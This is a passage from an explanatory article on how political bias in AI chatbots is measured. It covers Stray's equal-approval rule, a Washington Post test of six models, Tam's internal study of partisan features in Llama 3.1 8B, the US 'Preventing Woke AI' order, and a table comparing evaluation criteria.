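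Researchers could also limit which groups count as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule in which an answer has room for k positions, and any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population is guaranteed a place. Stray thinks considering more than three to five groups may be impractical. With five positions, a group would need a fifth of the population to qualify, so the rule would exclude people who believe the earth is flat but would still include a false belief held by a quarter of the public.

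Stray would leave flat-earthers out of an ordinary answer about the shape of the earth, but include their best arguments if the user were one of them or if a policy debate depended on the question. He hopes the arguments for a round earth would persuade flat-earthers. He also warns that someone could exploit the method by making a fringe view look more popular than it is. Networks of fake local news sites could do this.

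Stray and colleagues argue that facts and values are hard to separate, since people who dispute a fact often disagree about which sources to trust. But a developer can check whether a claim has good evidence before asking whether both sides like the wording. On vaccines and autism, the developer would first rule out the third answer, then use approval to choose between the other two. On a carbon tax, approval can play a much larger part in the choice.

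### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, The Washington Post tested six AI models on political questions. It sorted each answer by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
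| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers, and Claude in the other 57%. GPT-5.5 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once. Grok gave more such answers than any other model, but it gave even more left-leaning ones. These percentages are all consistent with a test of about 30 answers per model. If each model gave about 30, Claude and Grok differ by one answer, and only the large gaps in the table are meaningful.

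Claude's 43% is compatible with its scores of 95% and above on Anthropic's test because the two tests count different things. If someone asks a model whether the United States should have a single-payer health system and it argues only in favour, the Post counts the answer as left-leaning. In a paired test, one prompt might ask for the case in favour and the other for the case against, and a model that writes both equally well passes. A model can therefore argue any side on request and still favour the left when a user asks what should happen.

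Another difference is that OpenAI's grader rates how severe the bias in an answer is, while the Post's method treats mild and severe cases alike. A model that leaves out one side in a mild way on most questions could therefore still have a low average on OpenAI's scale. Different model versions may also account for some of the gap, since OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 and the Post tested GPT-5.5.

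The order of the models is more consistent than the percentages. In Anthropic's 2025 scores, Gemini was also ahead of Claude, and Claude ahead of GPT. In the study by Stray and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had the widest gap between liberal and conservative approval. Three different methods showed more slant in OpenAI's models than in Google's or Anthropic's. OpenAI's evaluation can't confirm or contradict this, because it covers only OpenAI's models.

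The form of the question can completely change the result. Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, chose conservative answers almost every time when Brookings gave it political quizzes, and one quiz placed it in the most right-wing category. Yet in the Post's test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the tests, or it may have trained Arya to pick conservative options without much changing the arguments it produces.

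The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so an answer that leaves them out isn't necessarily biased. Gemini, the most balanced model, was also the only one to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer new territory, which was that it could strengthen the economy. Some readers will admire that as fair, while others will see it as a reason not to require two sides on every question.

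### Partisan structure inside a model

All these tests judge the text a model produces. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked inside a model to find out whether balanced text means that its partisan patterns are gone. The study compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has only learned to continue text, with the Instruct version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions and behave acceptably.

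In earlier work, Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern in the Instruct model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Text gets a positive score if it resembles Republican tweets and a negative score if it resembles Democratic ones. For the new study, Tam gave both versions the openings of 84 sentences and measured how each scored.

The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, while the Instruct model's ranged only from −0.011 to 0.388. Their texts differed in the same way. Given the opening "Abortion access in America should be", the base model called abortion access a right, while the Instruct model called the topic complex and gave arguments for and against. Almost all the Instruct model's scores leaned slightly Republican, but its text didn't. Tam traced part of this lean in the scores to the model's formal, list-like style,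 which Republicans had used more often in the tweets.

Tam also identified five more specific features inside the model, such as one that responds to attacks on Joe Biden. Some were active in the base model on a few prompts, but none were active in the Instruct model on any prompt. Boosting a feature could make the base model's text partisan, while the Instruct model kept writing balanced text. In the earlier work, though, pushing the Instruct model along the whole partisan scale had made it reverse its positions and invent political authorities. Tam concludes that the training disconnected the partisan patterns from the model's writing without removing them.

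The comparison with the base model is weaker because Tam built the scale from the Instruct model. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship in the same way. The study also covers only one small model from 2024, and outsiders can't inspect most commercial models this way.

Partisan structure in a model isn't a fault in itself. A model can't explain either party's views fairly unless it has learned how Republicans and Democrats talk. If someone asks a single question and gets a balanced answer, the model's ability to write a partisan one does them no harm.

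Tam suggests that a model may pick up a user's politics from earlier messages in a conversation and start to write accordingly, but the study didn't test this. Developers could test it by running paired prompts after a chat in which the user has revealed a party preference. If the answers become less balanced, a good score on isolated prompts is a poor guide to what regular users see.

### What the US government means by neutral

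In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to Brookings, it is meant to limit the government to buying language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". It doesn't stop companies from selling other models to the public.

The order explains neutrality mostly by listing ideas it labels ideological, including "transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". A government can reasonably refuse to buy a system that promotes one party's ideas to users who didn't ask for them. But these examples all come from the left, so they give a developer little help in recognising a slant to the right. They also conflict with equal approval. If a user asks why Black and white Americans have different average incomes, many people on the left would expect a fair answer to mention systemic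 racism, while many on the right would expect other explanations.

Brookings regards the order as pressure to make chatbots more conservative in the name of neutrality, and recommends a shared industry standard that outsiders can test. In a May 2026 study, Stray and colleagues described the order as a mandate and reported that AI companies had responded by tuning their models to do well on neutrality tests. If so, the choice of test now affects the models' answers, and a company that tunes for one test may neglect faults that only another would reveal.

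### The criteria compared

| Criterion | What it measures | Who judges | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source balancing | The shares of left, centre and right outlets among the sources | Rating companies, or the outlets' audiences | What the model does with the sources, and whether their claims are true |
| Paired prompts | Whether opposing requests get equally good answers | An AI model | Unequal evidence, and a lean in answers to neutral questions |
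| OpenAI's evaluation | Five kinds of bias in a single answer | An AI model | The choice of web sources, and small differences in how well the model argues each side |
| Perceived slant | Which party an answer seems to favour | People from both parties | Whether the answer is useful, and disagreements within parties |
| Equal approval | How far people on each side of an issue accept the same answer | People on each side | Accuracy, when many people hold a false belief |
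| The Washington Post's test | How often an answer gives only one side's arguments | The newspaper | How good the arguments are, and whether the question has two reasonable sides |
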